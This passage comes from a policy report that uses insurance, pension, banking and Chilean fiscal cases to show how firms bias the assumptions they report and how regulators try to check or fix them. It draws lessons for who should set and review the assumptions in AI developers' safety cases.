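The appointed actuary was the natural person to examine what would happen if that assumption failed. But from 1991 to 1997, Roy Ranson was both appointed actuary and chief executive. According to Lord Penrose's official inquiry, the *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004), a staff actuary named Andrew Soundy learned around the end of 1993 how Equitable was dealing with the guarantees, and approached Ranson. Someone who doubts the appointed actuary's method can normally go to the chief executive, but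 at Equitable that would have meant going back to Ranson.

The board was in no position to step in. The minister who presented the findings to Parliament said that managers had not kept the board fully informed, and that Penrose had described a culture of "manipulation" and "concealment" among some managers (Hansard, 2004). The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigated the regulators, blamed them for letting one person hold both posts for more than six years, which meant they could no longer rely on the actuary as a whistle-blower. The Ombudsman also called their supervision "passive, reactive, and complacent".

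In Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose*, Chris Headdon, a former chief executive of Equitable, blames the Lords' ruling, arguing that it found a guarantee in the policies that nobody had previously thought was there. The ruling may well have been hard to predict, but Equitable's staff had expected a dispute. In April 1998 the manager in charge of actuarial projects warned in an internal paper of a general conflict with these policyholders, and Penrose notes that this was not the first warning.

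Ranson had signed the figures, but by the time the error became public, the profession could do little to penalise him. Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action* reported that a watchdog decided not to investigate him because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in the City again. The threat of losing a licence is weaker when a mistake can take a decade to surface, because the person who signed may have retired by then.

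Equitable shows how a sign-off can lose its value even when every signature is in place, though it is a single case and most insurers with appointed actuaries did not collapse. An AI developer would recreate Equitable's arrangement if the executive responsible for a model's release date also signed its safety case.

### What the claims later cost

Car and property insurers provide better evidence, because it soon becomes clear how accurate their estimates were. After a crash or a storm, the insurer sets aside money, called a loss reserve, for claims it has not yet paid. A low reserve makes this year's profit look higher and the company look safer. American rules require insurers to report revised estimates in later years, which allows back-testing (comparing past assumptions with what later happened).

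Suppose an insurer sets aside $100 million for one year's accidents. Five years later it has paid $90 million and expects to pay another $25 million, so the original reserve was $15 million too low. One such error may be bad luck, but luck is a poor explanation if insurers in financial trouble keep erring in the same direction.

*Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* (Petroni, 1992) found that managers of financially weak insurers set their reserves too low relative to other insurers, even after allowing for economic factors outside their control. *Discretionary Accounting for Loss Reserves in the Korean Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* found that weak insurers in Korea did the same between 1993 and 1995, while strong insurers tended to set aside too much.

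A later paper, *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012), also found strong evidence that weak insurers under-reserve more than others, but it casts doubt on the explanation that they do so to avoid attention from solvency regulators. It also found that insurers raise their reserves to save tax and to reduce the effect of regulators who hold down their premiums. Insurers therefore sometimes gain from looking worse off than they are, as did the British companies that hid their pension surpluses.

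The same paper warns that many earlier results depend on how researchers define the error. They can compare the first reserve with the insurer's revised estimate, as in the example, or with what it has paid. In the example, $25 million of the revised $115 million is still a forecast by the same company, which has a stake in the figure. If researchers use the revised estimate, an insurer that is slow to admit bad news will look more accurate than it was.

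Outside firms examine these reserves too. Gaver and Paterson (2001), in *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, studied the reserves that 465 American insurers set in 1993. They found that struggling insurers understated their reserves less when both the auditor and the actuary came from the largest accounting firms. A large firm has a reputation to protect and depends less on any one client than a small firm, which may rely on a few insurers for its income.

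But the insurer picks and pays both of them. An insurer with something to hide can look for a less demanding pair. That would produce the same correlation even if the large firms never corrected a reserve. Pressure for honest figures can also come from people with their own reasons to want them. Monferrà and Starita found that independent directors and an American insurer's main shareholder help to limit this kind of manipulation.

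State law requires insurers to undergo examinations, and they can't choose their state examiner. *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022), by Willie Reddic of Syracuse University and two co-authors, found that insurers report more conservative reserves after these examinations. This is encouraging for public review, but an insurer that had already set aside enough would make its reserve less accurate by raising it.

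It is less clear that stricter sign-off rules help. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and tightened the rules for auditors. Researchers disagree about whether insurers' reserves improved. A study from Illinois State University and the consultancy Pinnacle Actuarial Resources, reported in the trade magazine Carrier Management (2013), found the same patterns of error before and after the law.

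AI developers could back-test some of their parameters. A developer that assumed an attacker makes 100 attempts could check a year later how many attempts the accounts it banned had made. This check would miss attackers it never caught, but it would expose an assumption that was far too low. The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to test this way. If the true risk were 10% a year, a developer would still have a 73% chance of avoiding one for three years, and could easily conclude that its safeguards worked.

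### A second figure beside the first

Since 2023, American pension plans have had to publish a measure of their debt that many would rather not show. The rule comes from the Actuarial Standards Board, which sets professional standards for American actuaries. The board's *ASOP No. 4* (2024) traces the rule to a task force that suggested in 2016 including a solvency value in every funding valuation. After several drafts, this became the "low-default-risk obligation measure". NCPERS (2022) explains that the actuary may calculate it much like the usual debt figure, but has to replace the plan's expected return with the interest rate on very safe bonds.

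For the earlier promise of $100 in 20 years, a plan that assumes a 7.5% return would report a debt of $24. If safe bonds yield 4%, it would also report the debt at that rate, which is $46. Readers could then see that the plan relies on investment gains above the safe rate to cover almost half the cost.

The plan still pays the actuary who calculates the second figure. Paid advisers can share their clients' optimism, as some investment consultants to these plans may have done. But the standard restricts the choice of rate, so the actuary has much less room to please the client.

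The plan also chooses how to describe the figure. NIRS's *What the Low-Default-Risk Obligation Measure (LDROM) Is… And What It Is Not* (2023), a factsheet from a pension research group, stresses that the rule does not change how plans set their contributions. It also suggests that plans describe the gap between the two figures as "the expected taxpayer savings" from a diversified portfolio. In the example, the plan would present the $22 gap as a saving. That is defensible as an average, but taxpayers keep the saving only if the investments perform, and must make up the shortfall if they don't. A supporter of the rule argues in *ASOP 4 Update*, a post on an actuaries' forum, that the same gap should alert people to how far the reported debts understate the real ones.

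Nobody seems to have published a study of whether legislators, unions or lenders use the second figure. The average assumed return of public plans has levelled off since the rule took effect, so there is no sign that the figure pushed it down. This is weak evidence that the figure had no effect, because bond yields had risen by then and plans had less reason to lower their assumptions.

The rule also gives nobody a reason to act on the second figure, because a public plan only has to publish it. When American companies had to calculate their pension debts twice, a bad result under the government's assumptions could force them to pay more into the plan.

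### One public actuary for 87 funds

The local government pension scheme in England and Wales has 87 separate funds and over six million members. Each fund has its own actuary and its own assumptions, so a fund may look healthy because it has more money or because its assumptions are more optimistic. The Government Actuary's Department reviews every fund's valuation under section 13 of the Public Service Pensions Act 2013. It recalculates the results on common assumptions and flags the funds that stand out.

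An invented pair of funds shows why this is useful. Each owes £100 in 20 years.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside | £40 | £43 |
| Discount rate the fund chose | 5% | 4% |
| Share of the debt covered, at its own rate | 106% | 94% |
| Share of the debt covered, at a common rate of 4.5% | 96% | 104% |

Fund A reports a surplus and Fund B a deficit, although B has more money for the same promise. Applying the same rate to both funds would show that B is better funded, even if it isn't the right rate.

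In August 2024, the Government Actuary's Department published *Review of LGPS fund valuations*, which covers the 2022 valuations. It reports that 26 of the 87 funds were in deficit, although the scheme as a whole had grown stronger, with assets up from £290 billion to £366 billion in three years. The department found that the valuations complied with the regulations and made three recommendations, including to consider whether funds should be more consistent so that readers could compare them more easily.

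This was the third such review, so publicity alone had not made the funds' assumptions uniform, though earlier reviews did lead the funds to present their main results in a standard "dashboard". The stronger finances are not good evidence that the reviews work, since rising investments would have helped the funds anyway.

The funds cannot dismiss the department, and the report embarrasses those with unusual results. *The 2022 Section 13 report* (McInroy, 2024), a note from the actuarial firm Hymans Robertson, gives as its first point for clients that the review "publicly identifies where your Fund sits relative to your peers". A fund that falls short of the law's aims decides for itself how to respond, although the minister can order further steps.

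A comparison with peers cannot catch a mistake that every fund makes. It can also come late, as the 2022 review did, appearing more than two years after the date of the valuations it covered and less than eight months before the next ones. Public bodies are not always vigilant checkers either. The Ombudsman had called two bodies' supervision of Equitable Life complacent, and one of them was the Government Actuary's Department.

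### Florida's hurricane models

After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in Florida, the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. It examines the computer models that insurers use to justify their premiums. These models simulate thousands of storms, estimate the wind at each house, and calculate the resulting damage and insurance claims. The companies that build the models guard their assumptions as trade secrets. The Florida Senate accepts their argument that a competitor could copy a model from a full description, making it worthless to its owner.

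The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology deals with this by sending experts to the company, as its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) describes. The state hires a team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists, and considers conflicts of interest when it selects them. The team can see the code, data and trade secrets. It also supervises live runs of the model, so that the company can't retune it to produce a convenient answer.

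The company may remove trade secrets from the team's report. If the team disputes that a passage is secret, the passage goes into a sealed envelope, which the commissioners open in a closed meeting before they vote in public. A company can therefore keep evidence from the public, as OpenAI can with its embedded assessors, but it can't cite trade secrecy to keep that evidence from the commissioners.

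Their vote matters because an insurer must use an accepted model in its rate requests and may not adjust it. Approval also expires, and the August list from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) gives November 1, 2027 as the date for the current hurricane models from Moody's and Verisk.

In April 2025, five of the state's experts spent four days with Impact Forecasting, whose latest updates had raised its estimate of average hurricane losses in Florida by 20.1%. The *Professional Team Report* (2025) shows that before the visit they had asked why changes to the storm component alone moved estimated losses by up to 30% in several counties. They then went through the causes with the company and verified that the model met the standards. In June the commission approved all six models that companies had submitted, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays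 all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025). The perfect pass rate might mean that the test is easy, or that companies know the standards in advance and fix problems during the review.

The process has stopped at least one model. In 2007 Risk Management Solutions (RMS) wanted to replace the long-term hurricane average with a five-year forecast that drew on the opinions of selected scientists. Consumer groups complained that such forecasts had raised estimated losses by up to 90% in some areas. Claims Journal (2007) reported that RMS withdrew the model after the state's reviewers could not verify that it had chosen and questioned its scientists acceptably.

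RMS argued that the long-term average badly underestimated the danger in a period of frequent hurricanes, and an insurance industry economist accused Florida of "wholesale denial over hurricanes". RMS could not show that its method was sound, and that was enough for the reviewers, who did not have to settle who was right about the next five years. A reviewer of an AI safety case could apply the same test to an expert survey about attackers.

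State funding makes the reviewers independent of the companies but dependent on the state. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. Florida's chief financial officer fills all five seats. The visiting team still had specialists in these fields, but they advise and do not vote.

The commission is also better at finding errors than at resolving differences of judgment. In 2013 it withdrew its approval of an RMS model because of an error that changed estimated losses by well under 1%, then approved the corrected version, as the law firm Colodny Fass (2013) described in *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Approves Corrected RMS Model*. Yet the commission accepts far larger disagreements between models. It defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, so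 two accurate models can give very different estimates for the same street.

*Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) compared the seven models the commission had approved. In the riskiest quarter of Florida's ZIP codes, the lowest estimates were about the same as the average estimate for the next-riskiest quarter. The companies had largely the same storm records, so most of the disagreement came from their assumptions and judgments.

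Homeowners pay higher premiums when the models disagree more. Heitfield found this by comparing premiums within the same ZIP code between 2019 and 2021, when large changes to some of the models moved their estimates closer together or further apart. If the spread between models had been 10% smaller in 2021, a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90 a year.

Heitfield offers two explanations. Insurers may charge extra when they are unsure of the risk, or they may pick the most pessimistic approved model to justify a higher price. The data cannot distinguish between the two. If the second is correct, insurers can still choose among models in their own interest, even though the commission has checked every one. Since 2023, Florida has let insurers average two or more approved models, according to Insurance Journal. The average can never exceed the highest loss estimate among the models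 used, but the insurer still chooses which models to include.

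## What happens when the choice is taken from the firm or divided?

Actuaries, auditors and state reviewers examine an assumption after a firm has chosen it. Governments have also tried taking away all or part of that choice. American pension law fixes the assumption, while Britain's pensions regulator sets a default that pension schemes can depart from if they justify it. Bank regulators estimate some parameters and leave others to the banks, and Chile's government asks panels of outside economists for estimates. All four arrangements limited the influence of the party with the most to gain, but the pressure for a convenient answer often reappeared elsewhere.

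### A discount rate fixed by law

Before 2008, American companies could largely choose the assumptions behind their normal pension contributions, and companies with underfunded plans tended to choose lenient ones. After several large plans defaulted, Congress passed the Pension Protection Act of 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Summary of the Pension Protection Act of 2006* describes it as the most comprehensive reform of the country's pension laws since 1974.

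Under the Act, the Treasury publishes three discount rates, based on two-year averages of high-quality corporate bond yields. The first applies to pensions due within five years, the second to those due in the following 15 years, and the third to anything later. The Treasury also prescribes how long plans must assume their members will live. Under the original rules, a company with an underfunded plan normally had seven years to make up the shortfall.

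A weak company could no longer value its pensions at a higher rate than a strong one, but the Act made an exception for airlines from the start. An airline that froze its plan could spread its shortfall over 17 years and use a rate of 8.85% (Groom Law Group, 2006). At 8.85%, $100 due in 20 years counts as a debt of $18, compared with $31 at 6%. Several large airlines were in or near bankruptcy at the time, so Congress still gave a lenient rate to some of the companies that most needed one.

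A prescribed number can also go out of date. In the 2000s, the government's calculation of pension debts still relied on a mortality table from 1983. The Act therefore required the Treasury to revise its tables at least every ten years. In 2014, American actuaries published new tables showing longer lives, but companies did not have to use them for funding until 2018. A company with a large plan can ask to use a table built from the deaths of the plan's own members, if there is enough data.

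### How Congress eased the rate

By 2012 bond yields had fallen to historic lows, which made pension debts look larger and raised the contributions companies owed. Congress responded by requiring each discount rate to stay within a set range, at first within 10% of its average over the previous 25 years.

Suppose bonds yield 4% but their 25-year average is 6.5%. The lowest permitted rate is then 90% of 6.5%, or 5.85%. At that rate, a promise to pay $100 in 20 years counts as a debt of $32, although it would count as $46 at the current yield.

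Congress meant the permitted range to widen each year until current yields mattered again. It kept postponing this.

| Year | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Kept each rate within 10% of its 25-year average, with the range due to widen from 2013 |
| 2014 | Postponed the widening |
| 2015 | Postponed it again, by three years |
| 2021 | Narrowed the range to 5%, treated any 25-year average below 5% as 5%, gave companies 15 years to make up a shortfall, and later that year extended the narrow range to 2030 |

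The consultancy October Three estimated in *Implications of MAP-21 for DB plan finance 2013* that the 2012 law raised the most important interest rates by 1 to 1.5 percentage points in 2013 and cut reported pension debts by 15% to 18%. Before 2008, companies' own choices had reduced these debts by only about a tenth on average, though the two figures cover different years and use different interest rates.

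Congress had a financial interest too. Companies deduct pension contributions from their taxable profits, so lower contributions raise tax revenue at first. October Three's *Pension Funding Relief / PBGC Premium Increases* reports that the 2012 relief passed as one of the "revenue raisers" in a bill on transport and student loans. The companies would still owe the pensions and deduct the contributions later, but the budget for the next few years looked better.

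Congress had a reasonable case for some relief. Yields in 2012 were unusually low, and a company forced to make a large payment into its pension plan might have cut jobs or investment during a weak recovery. If yields had soon returned to normal, the 25-year average would have been the better guide. In 2013, October Three thought the relief could end well before 2020 unless rates fell back. Rates fell during 2014, and Congress extended the relief (American Academy of Actuaries, 2018).

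Russell Investments' *Is this funding stabilization or funding stagnation?* objects that Congress gave the relief to every company, even those that could afford the full contributions. A rich company with a badly underfunded plan could reduce its payments as easily as a struggling one.

The change was at least public. Anyone could read the new range in the statute, and the Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2013-01* (2013) explains that plans had to tell their members how it affected the plan's funding. If an employer had instead chosen for itself a rate that made its plan look better funded, members would have found it harder to learn how much difference the choice made.

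### A default with a right to depart

British company pension schemes have trustees, who value the pensions promised and agree with the employer how to fill any funding shortfall. Since November 2024, a code from The Pensions Regulator has offered them two routes. On the Fast Track route, a scheme has to meet set parameters. On the Bespoke route, it can choose other assumptions within the law, but its trustees have to explain and support them.

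| Parameter | Fast Track limit |
|---|---|
| Discount rate once the scheme is mature | No more than 0.5 percentage points above the yield on British government bonds |
| When most schemes count as mature | When the remaining payments are on average about ten years away |
| Time to make up a shortfall | Six years before the scheme is mature, three years afterwards |
| Investment risk | A prescribed market shock must not damage the scheme's funding by more than a set amount |

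Suppose government bonds yield 4.5%. A mature Fast Track scheme could discount future payments at up to 5%, so it would value £100 due in ten years at £61 or more. Trustees who wanted to use 6% would value it at £56 and would have to go Bespoke. They might argue that the employer is strong enough to cover any losses on riskier investments. The regulator could then examine that argument instead of reading every scheme's valuation equally closely.

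Fast Track schemes also have to provide less information, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. This gives trustees a reason to stay within the limits even if their employer would prefer a higher rate.

The regulator first planned to measure the risk in every Bespoke scheme against the Fast Track parameters. Critics worried that this would turn those parameters from a default into the standard for every scheme. In its *Defined benefit funding code of practice consultation response*, the regulator discusses this possible loss of flexibility and describes the Fast Track as a way to filter schemes for closer attention.

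Early figures suggest that most schemes take Fast Track, the easier route. The Pensions Regulator had received 34 valuations under the new code by 17 November 2025, of which 28 (82%) were Fast Track and six were Bespoke (*Actuarial valuations submitted under the new funding code*, 2025). If these 34 were a random sample, the true share of Fast Track valuations could plausibly be between two thirds and nine tenths. The sample is probably not random, since a scheme with a simple, healthy valuation can finish it sooner than one that has to negotiate with a reluctant employer.

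The regulator expects about 80% of schemes to be able to meet the Fast Track limits, and said in *TPR pushes for clear endgame planning* in 2026 that experience so far supports this. However, schemes that can meet the limits might still choose another route. The regulator has not yet published a fuller breakdown of how many schemes chose each route, and plans to analyse the first year's valuations once it has most of them.

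Passing is also easy at the moment. The consultancy LCP cites the regulator's estimate that 90% of schemes had more money at the end of 2025 than their own funding targets required. When the actuarial firm Hymans Robertson tested an earlier version of the Fast Track on a representative sample of its clients, only 30% would have passed all four of the tests then proposed, as Roach reported in *70% of DB schemes not on course to meet TPR's 'fast track' DB rules*. The regulator later changed the tests, and higher bond yields reduced the schemes' debts.

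The arrangement has therefore not yet faced the situation that led Congress to ease the American rates. If yields fell sharply and most schemes failed the Fast Track, employers would have a reason to press for looser limits, and the regulator would have more Bespoke valuations to examine. The regulator could respond faster than Congress because the Fast Track is not in the legislation. That speed would help if the limits had become unrealistic, but it would also make it easier for the regulator to give in to employers.

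The regulator has for now left the limits unchanged for the second year of valuations, according to Pensions Age's *90% of DB schemes in surplus as focus shifts to endgame planning*. The regulator promises in its *Annual funding statement 2026* to take into account that material changes to the tests can affect how schemes approach their valuations.

### Dividing the parameters between bank and regulator

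A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take the first losses if borrowers don't repay. Until 2007, German banks generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, however risky the company was. An international agreement called Basel II then let large banks calculate the requirement with their own models.

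The expected loss on a loan is the amount outstanding, multiplied by the chance that the borrower defaults and by the share the bank would lose in a default. A €100 loan with a 1% chance of default and a 45% loss in a default has an expected loss of €0.45. Capital has to cover much larger losses than this, but the Basel formula for it uses the same inputs.

Under the "foundation" approach, the bank estimates only the chance of default and the regulator supplies the share lost, whereas under the "advanced" approach the bank estimates both. The share lost has a larger effect on capital than the chance of default. Halving the share lost halves the capital, but halving the chance of default from 2% to 1% reduces the capital for a typical corporate loan by only about a fifth, and halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% for a very safe borrower reduces it by about a third.

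### The same borrower, estimated for different purposes

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used Germany's switch to the new system to test whether banks estimate risk differently when the estimates determine how much capital they must hold. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data adopted the models. Supervisors approved one group of loans at a time, often over several years, so for a while only some of each bank's estimates affected its capital requirement.

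Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks. Both estimate its chance of default over the next year, and they should reach similar answers. The first bank's estimate already determines how much capital it must hold against the loan. The second bank still uses the old fixed requirement, so it gains nothing from a low estimate.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined capital requirements. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital required for a €100 loan from around €6 to about €5.20.

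Actual defaults showed the opposite pattern. Among loans where the estimate determined capital, banks expected 1.8% to default within a year on average, but between 2.1% and 3.0% did, depending on the year. Among their other loans, banks expected 2.6% to default, and between 1.9% and 2.6% did. On average, banks understated the default rate for the first group in every year from 2008 to 2012, through both the recession and the recovery.

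The safest-looking loans had the largest errors. The table divides the loans into four equal groups by the bank's estimate and gives the capital needed for €100 of unsecured lending.

| Bank's estimated chance of default | Capital using the bank's estimates | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
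| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates throughout would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests that they knew those borrowers were riskier. But Behn and colleagues can't rule out an innocent explanation, in which the bank with the most optimistic view of a company offers it the best terms and wins the loan. Loans would then tend to go to banks that had underestimated the risk, even if every bank was honest.

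Supervisors had approved every model but still missed the pattern. They checked hundreds of models separately, so each check included few defaults. They also did not see the interest rates. A supervisor could easily have spotted a drop in the estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans moved to the new system, but banks did not noticeably lower those estimates. The bias was greater in new loans, which had no earlier estimate to compare against.

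### Did fixing one of the numbers help?

Behn and colleagues compared about 100,000 loans under the foundation approach with about 132,000 under the advanced one. From 2010 to 2012, banks underestimated the chance of default more under the foundation approach, where it was the only number they could choose. Yet loans under the advanced approach had lower capital requirements and went on to lose more money. Fixing the share lost may therefore have led banks to understate the chance of default more, while still reducing the total understatement of risk. These comparisons are of averages, because there were too few data to reliably compare the same company at two banks.

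*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) uses American data on large loans that several banks share, so that each bank estimates the risk of the same loan at the same time. The 2014 working paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. It compares each bank's estimate with the median among the banks sharing the loan. One bank's estimates of the chance of default averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

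Banks with less capital reported less risk. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower put a borrower's chance of default about 0.07 percentage points lower, and the median estimate was 0.7%. Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself at other times, so it can't be due only to some banks having consistently bolder managers. The pattern was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about.

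These banks also estimated the share lost, but those estimates had no such link to their capital. Plosser and Santos suggest that a bank can lower its estimate of the chance of default without attracting much attention, but would have to change its estimate of the share lost noticeably to save as much capital. If so, a regulator that fixes only the share lost would leave the banks in control of the estimate they were already skewing.

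The two studies differ on which loans are most affected. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement among safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital affected estimates more for risky ones. They also measure different things. Plosser and Santos compare banks with each other, so their method would not detect optimism that all 15 banks shared equally. Some of the 15 were also still preparing to use their models and did not yet gain from a low estimate.

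### A floor under the total

The Basel Committee, the group of bank regulators behind these agreements, added an "output floor" in 2017. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's standard method would give. If the standard method gives a bank €100 billion and its models give €55 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.4 billion.

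The German figures give a rough idea of what this would correct. The standard requirement for unsecured loans to companies without a credit rating is €8 per €100, so the floor for a bank that made only such loans would be €5.80. That is close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied for the safest group in the table. For the second group, the floor closes only about half of the gap between the banks' own figure and the one that defaults implied. It changes nothing for the third group, because the banks' own figure of €6.70 was already above the floor, though well below the €9.40 that defaults implied.

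A bank at the floor gains nothing from a more optimistic model, but it also gains nothing from safer lending. Suppose the floor requires two banks to hold €5.8 billion of capital each. One understates its risks, and the other really lends only to very safe companies. The careful bank could make riskier loans of the same standard class without needing more capital.

*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) defends the floor by citing studies in which banks' risk-weighted assets differed by more than their portfolios could explain. Without some limit on these differences, investors and supervisors can't easily compare banks' capital ratios.

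### Where the floor stands in December 2026

| | Start | Full floor |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | January 2025 | 72.5% from 2030, with some relief until the end of 2032 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | 2030 |
| United States | The March 2026 proposal has no floor for market risk | None planned |

American negotiators insisted on the floor in 2017 (*Europe’s next chore*), but the March 2026 US proposal dropped the floor for market risk, the risk of losses on a bank's trading. A member of the Federal Reserve's board objected that the proposal "meaningfully deviates downward" from the Basel standards (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had rejected "blind adherence" to global standards, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*. On 1 December she told Congress that she expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the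 year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

Britain's final rules came out in January 2026, two years after much of the preparation was due under the original plan. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) confirms that the full floor should still apply from 2030.

In Europe, the dispute has moved from the banks' models to the design of the floor. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average increase in European banks' risk-weighted assets at 8% by 2033. Until the end of 2032, European banks may use a lower standard weight for many companies without a credit rating, which lowers the floor. Making that relief permanent would reduce the requirement more than the other options under discussion, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026).

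France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resist them (Wilkes, 2026, in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). A senior French official argued in December that repairs to banks' models had already dealt with the unexplained differences (Alexander, 2026, in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). The European bank lobby AFME, in *US Basel III proposals mark major step in completing global banking reforms*, also contrasts the larger increase facing EU banks with the limited effect it expects on American ones, but a rival's lighter rules are not evidence about whether a German borrower will default.

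### An independent panel in Chile

Copper provides a large part of the Chilean government's revenue, and its price can double or halve within a few years. Since 2001, the government has tried to base its spending on "structural" revenue, which is what it would collect if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were growing along its trend. It saves the excess when actual revenue is higher than this, and borrows or draws on savings when it is lower.

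Suppose the government receives $1 billion for every ten cents on the price of a pound of copper. If the market price is $3 and the long-run price is $2, the government should treat $10 billion of this year's revenue as temporary. A finance minister who could assume a long-run price of $3 could spend that $10 billion and still claim to have followed the rule.

Outside experts therefore supply the two estimates. Each member of one panel forecasts the average copper price over the next ten years. Officials discard the highest and lowest forecasts and average the rest, so one eccentric or partisan member can't change the result much. Officials use a second panel's forecasts of investment, the workforce and productivity to calculate the economy's trend.

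Jeffrey Frankel, an economist at Harvard, compared official forecasts from 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). Governments were too optimistic on average, especially in booms and when they looked further ahead. They overestimated the budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Their average error for economic growth three years ahead was 1.8 percentage points.

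Euro-area governments, which had to keep their deficits below a legal limit, made even more optimistic forecasts than other governments. A limit on the forecast deficit gives a government a reason to change the forecast, and these governments produced their own forecasts. Chile also had a budget rule, but its official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even during booms. It saved much of its copper revenue in the 2000s and had about $20 billion in its stabilisation fund when the financial crisis arrived.

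Frankel's comparison can't establish that the panels made Chile's forecasts less optimistic. Chile is one country, and copper prices rose enormously during the period he studied, which would make almost any government's budget forecasts look cautious. The contrast with the euro area is still useful, because it is hard to explain why forecasts were more optimistic under a budget rule there but less optimistic under one in Chile without considering who made them.

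### What the panels could not control

The independent panels still made mistakes. For the 2007 budget, the copper panel assumed a long-run price of about $1.20 a pound, but copper averaged more than $3 that year and roughly $3 over the following decade. The low estimate led the government to save more than it needed to. That is usually the safer error for a budget, but it also delayed spending that Chile could have afforded.

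The growth panel later erred the other way. For the 2013 budget, after a decade of high copper prices, its forecasts implied trend growth of about 5% a year, but the economy grew by only about 2% a year between 2014 and 2019. Overestimating the trend makes a lasting fall in revenue look temporary, and so permits more borrowing. The panel's members had no budget to protect, but they had lived through the same boom as everyone else.

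Other criticism concerns the parts of the rule that the government, rather than the panels, controls, including the target. Chile's government first aimed for a structural surplus of 1% of national income. It lowered the target to 0.5% for 2008 and to zero for 2009, then missed the 2009 target. There were good reasons to spend more in a financial crisis, but the rule contained no procedure for suspending the target or returning to it. A commission led by Vittorio Corbo, a former central bank governor, reviewed the rule after the crisis and recommended an independent fiscal council. Chile created an advisory council in 2013 and gave its successor legal autonomy in 2019.

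The finance ministry also still forecasts tax revenue, even if it accepts both panels' figures. In 2024 revenue fell far short of its forecast, and the structural deficit was about 3.3% of national income against a target of 1.9%. The fiscal council had warned about optimistic revenue forecasts but could not replace them. Government debt rose from about 4% of national income in 2007 to about 42% in 2024. Earthquakes, protests, the pandemic and slower growth caused part of that increase, so it does not measure how well the panels worked.

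### What each arrangement fixed and displaced

| Arrangement | What the firm or ministry could no longer do | Where the pressure or error appeared instead |
|---|---|---|
| American pension law | Choose a high discount rate because its plan was short of money | Congress, which raised the permitted rates for every company |
| Britain's Fast Track | Use lenient assumptions without explaining them | Not yet clear, because most schemes can easily pass |
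| Foundation approach for banks | Lower the share lost in a default | Estimates of the chance of default |
| Output floor | Reduce its total much below the standard method | The standard weights, the reliefs and the timetable |
| Chile's panels | Assume a convenient copper price or growth trend | The target, the revenue forecasts and the panels' own honest mistakes |

The displaced pressure was easier to see in some cases than in others. Congress had to pass a law to raise the pension rates, and a consultancy could estimate the effect within months. Chile's finance ministry had to announce each new target. The German banks' estimates looked ordinary individually, and researchers needed access to the central bank's confidential loan records to find that they were too low.

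## How could the choice be divided for AI?

Proposals for AI range from letting the developer choose every parameter to having a government set several. Most writers on the subject want something in between. They disagree more about what should happen when one of the safety case's assumptions looks weak than about who should write the case.

### The argument for leaving it to developers

Buhl and colleagues make the best argument for flexibility. To check that a model is safe enough, a regulator can write specific rules for testing and safeguards, or it can let the developer choose its methods and then judge the resulting safety case. They think the second approach suits frontier AI better. Nobody yet knows which steps reliably reduce the risk, so a rule might require something useless, and rules are slow to change. Developers also know more than regulators, and some of what they know is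 hard to write down. Finally, there are only a handful of developers, all well funded, so a regulator can read each safety case closely and the companies can afford to write them.

These are reasons to let a developer choose its methods, but not its acceptability threshold. Buhl and colleagues also think a regulator could learn from early safety cases which practices work, then turn those into rules for later models of similar capability. A developer would then make a given choice itself only until someone understood that choice well enough to write a rule.

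### Making developers defend their choices

Barnett and Thiergart would also let the developer choose, but would require it to publish a list of its assumptions and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. The developer could withhold anything that might show attackers a new method.

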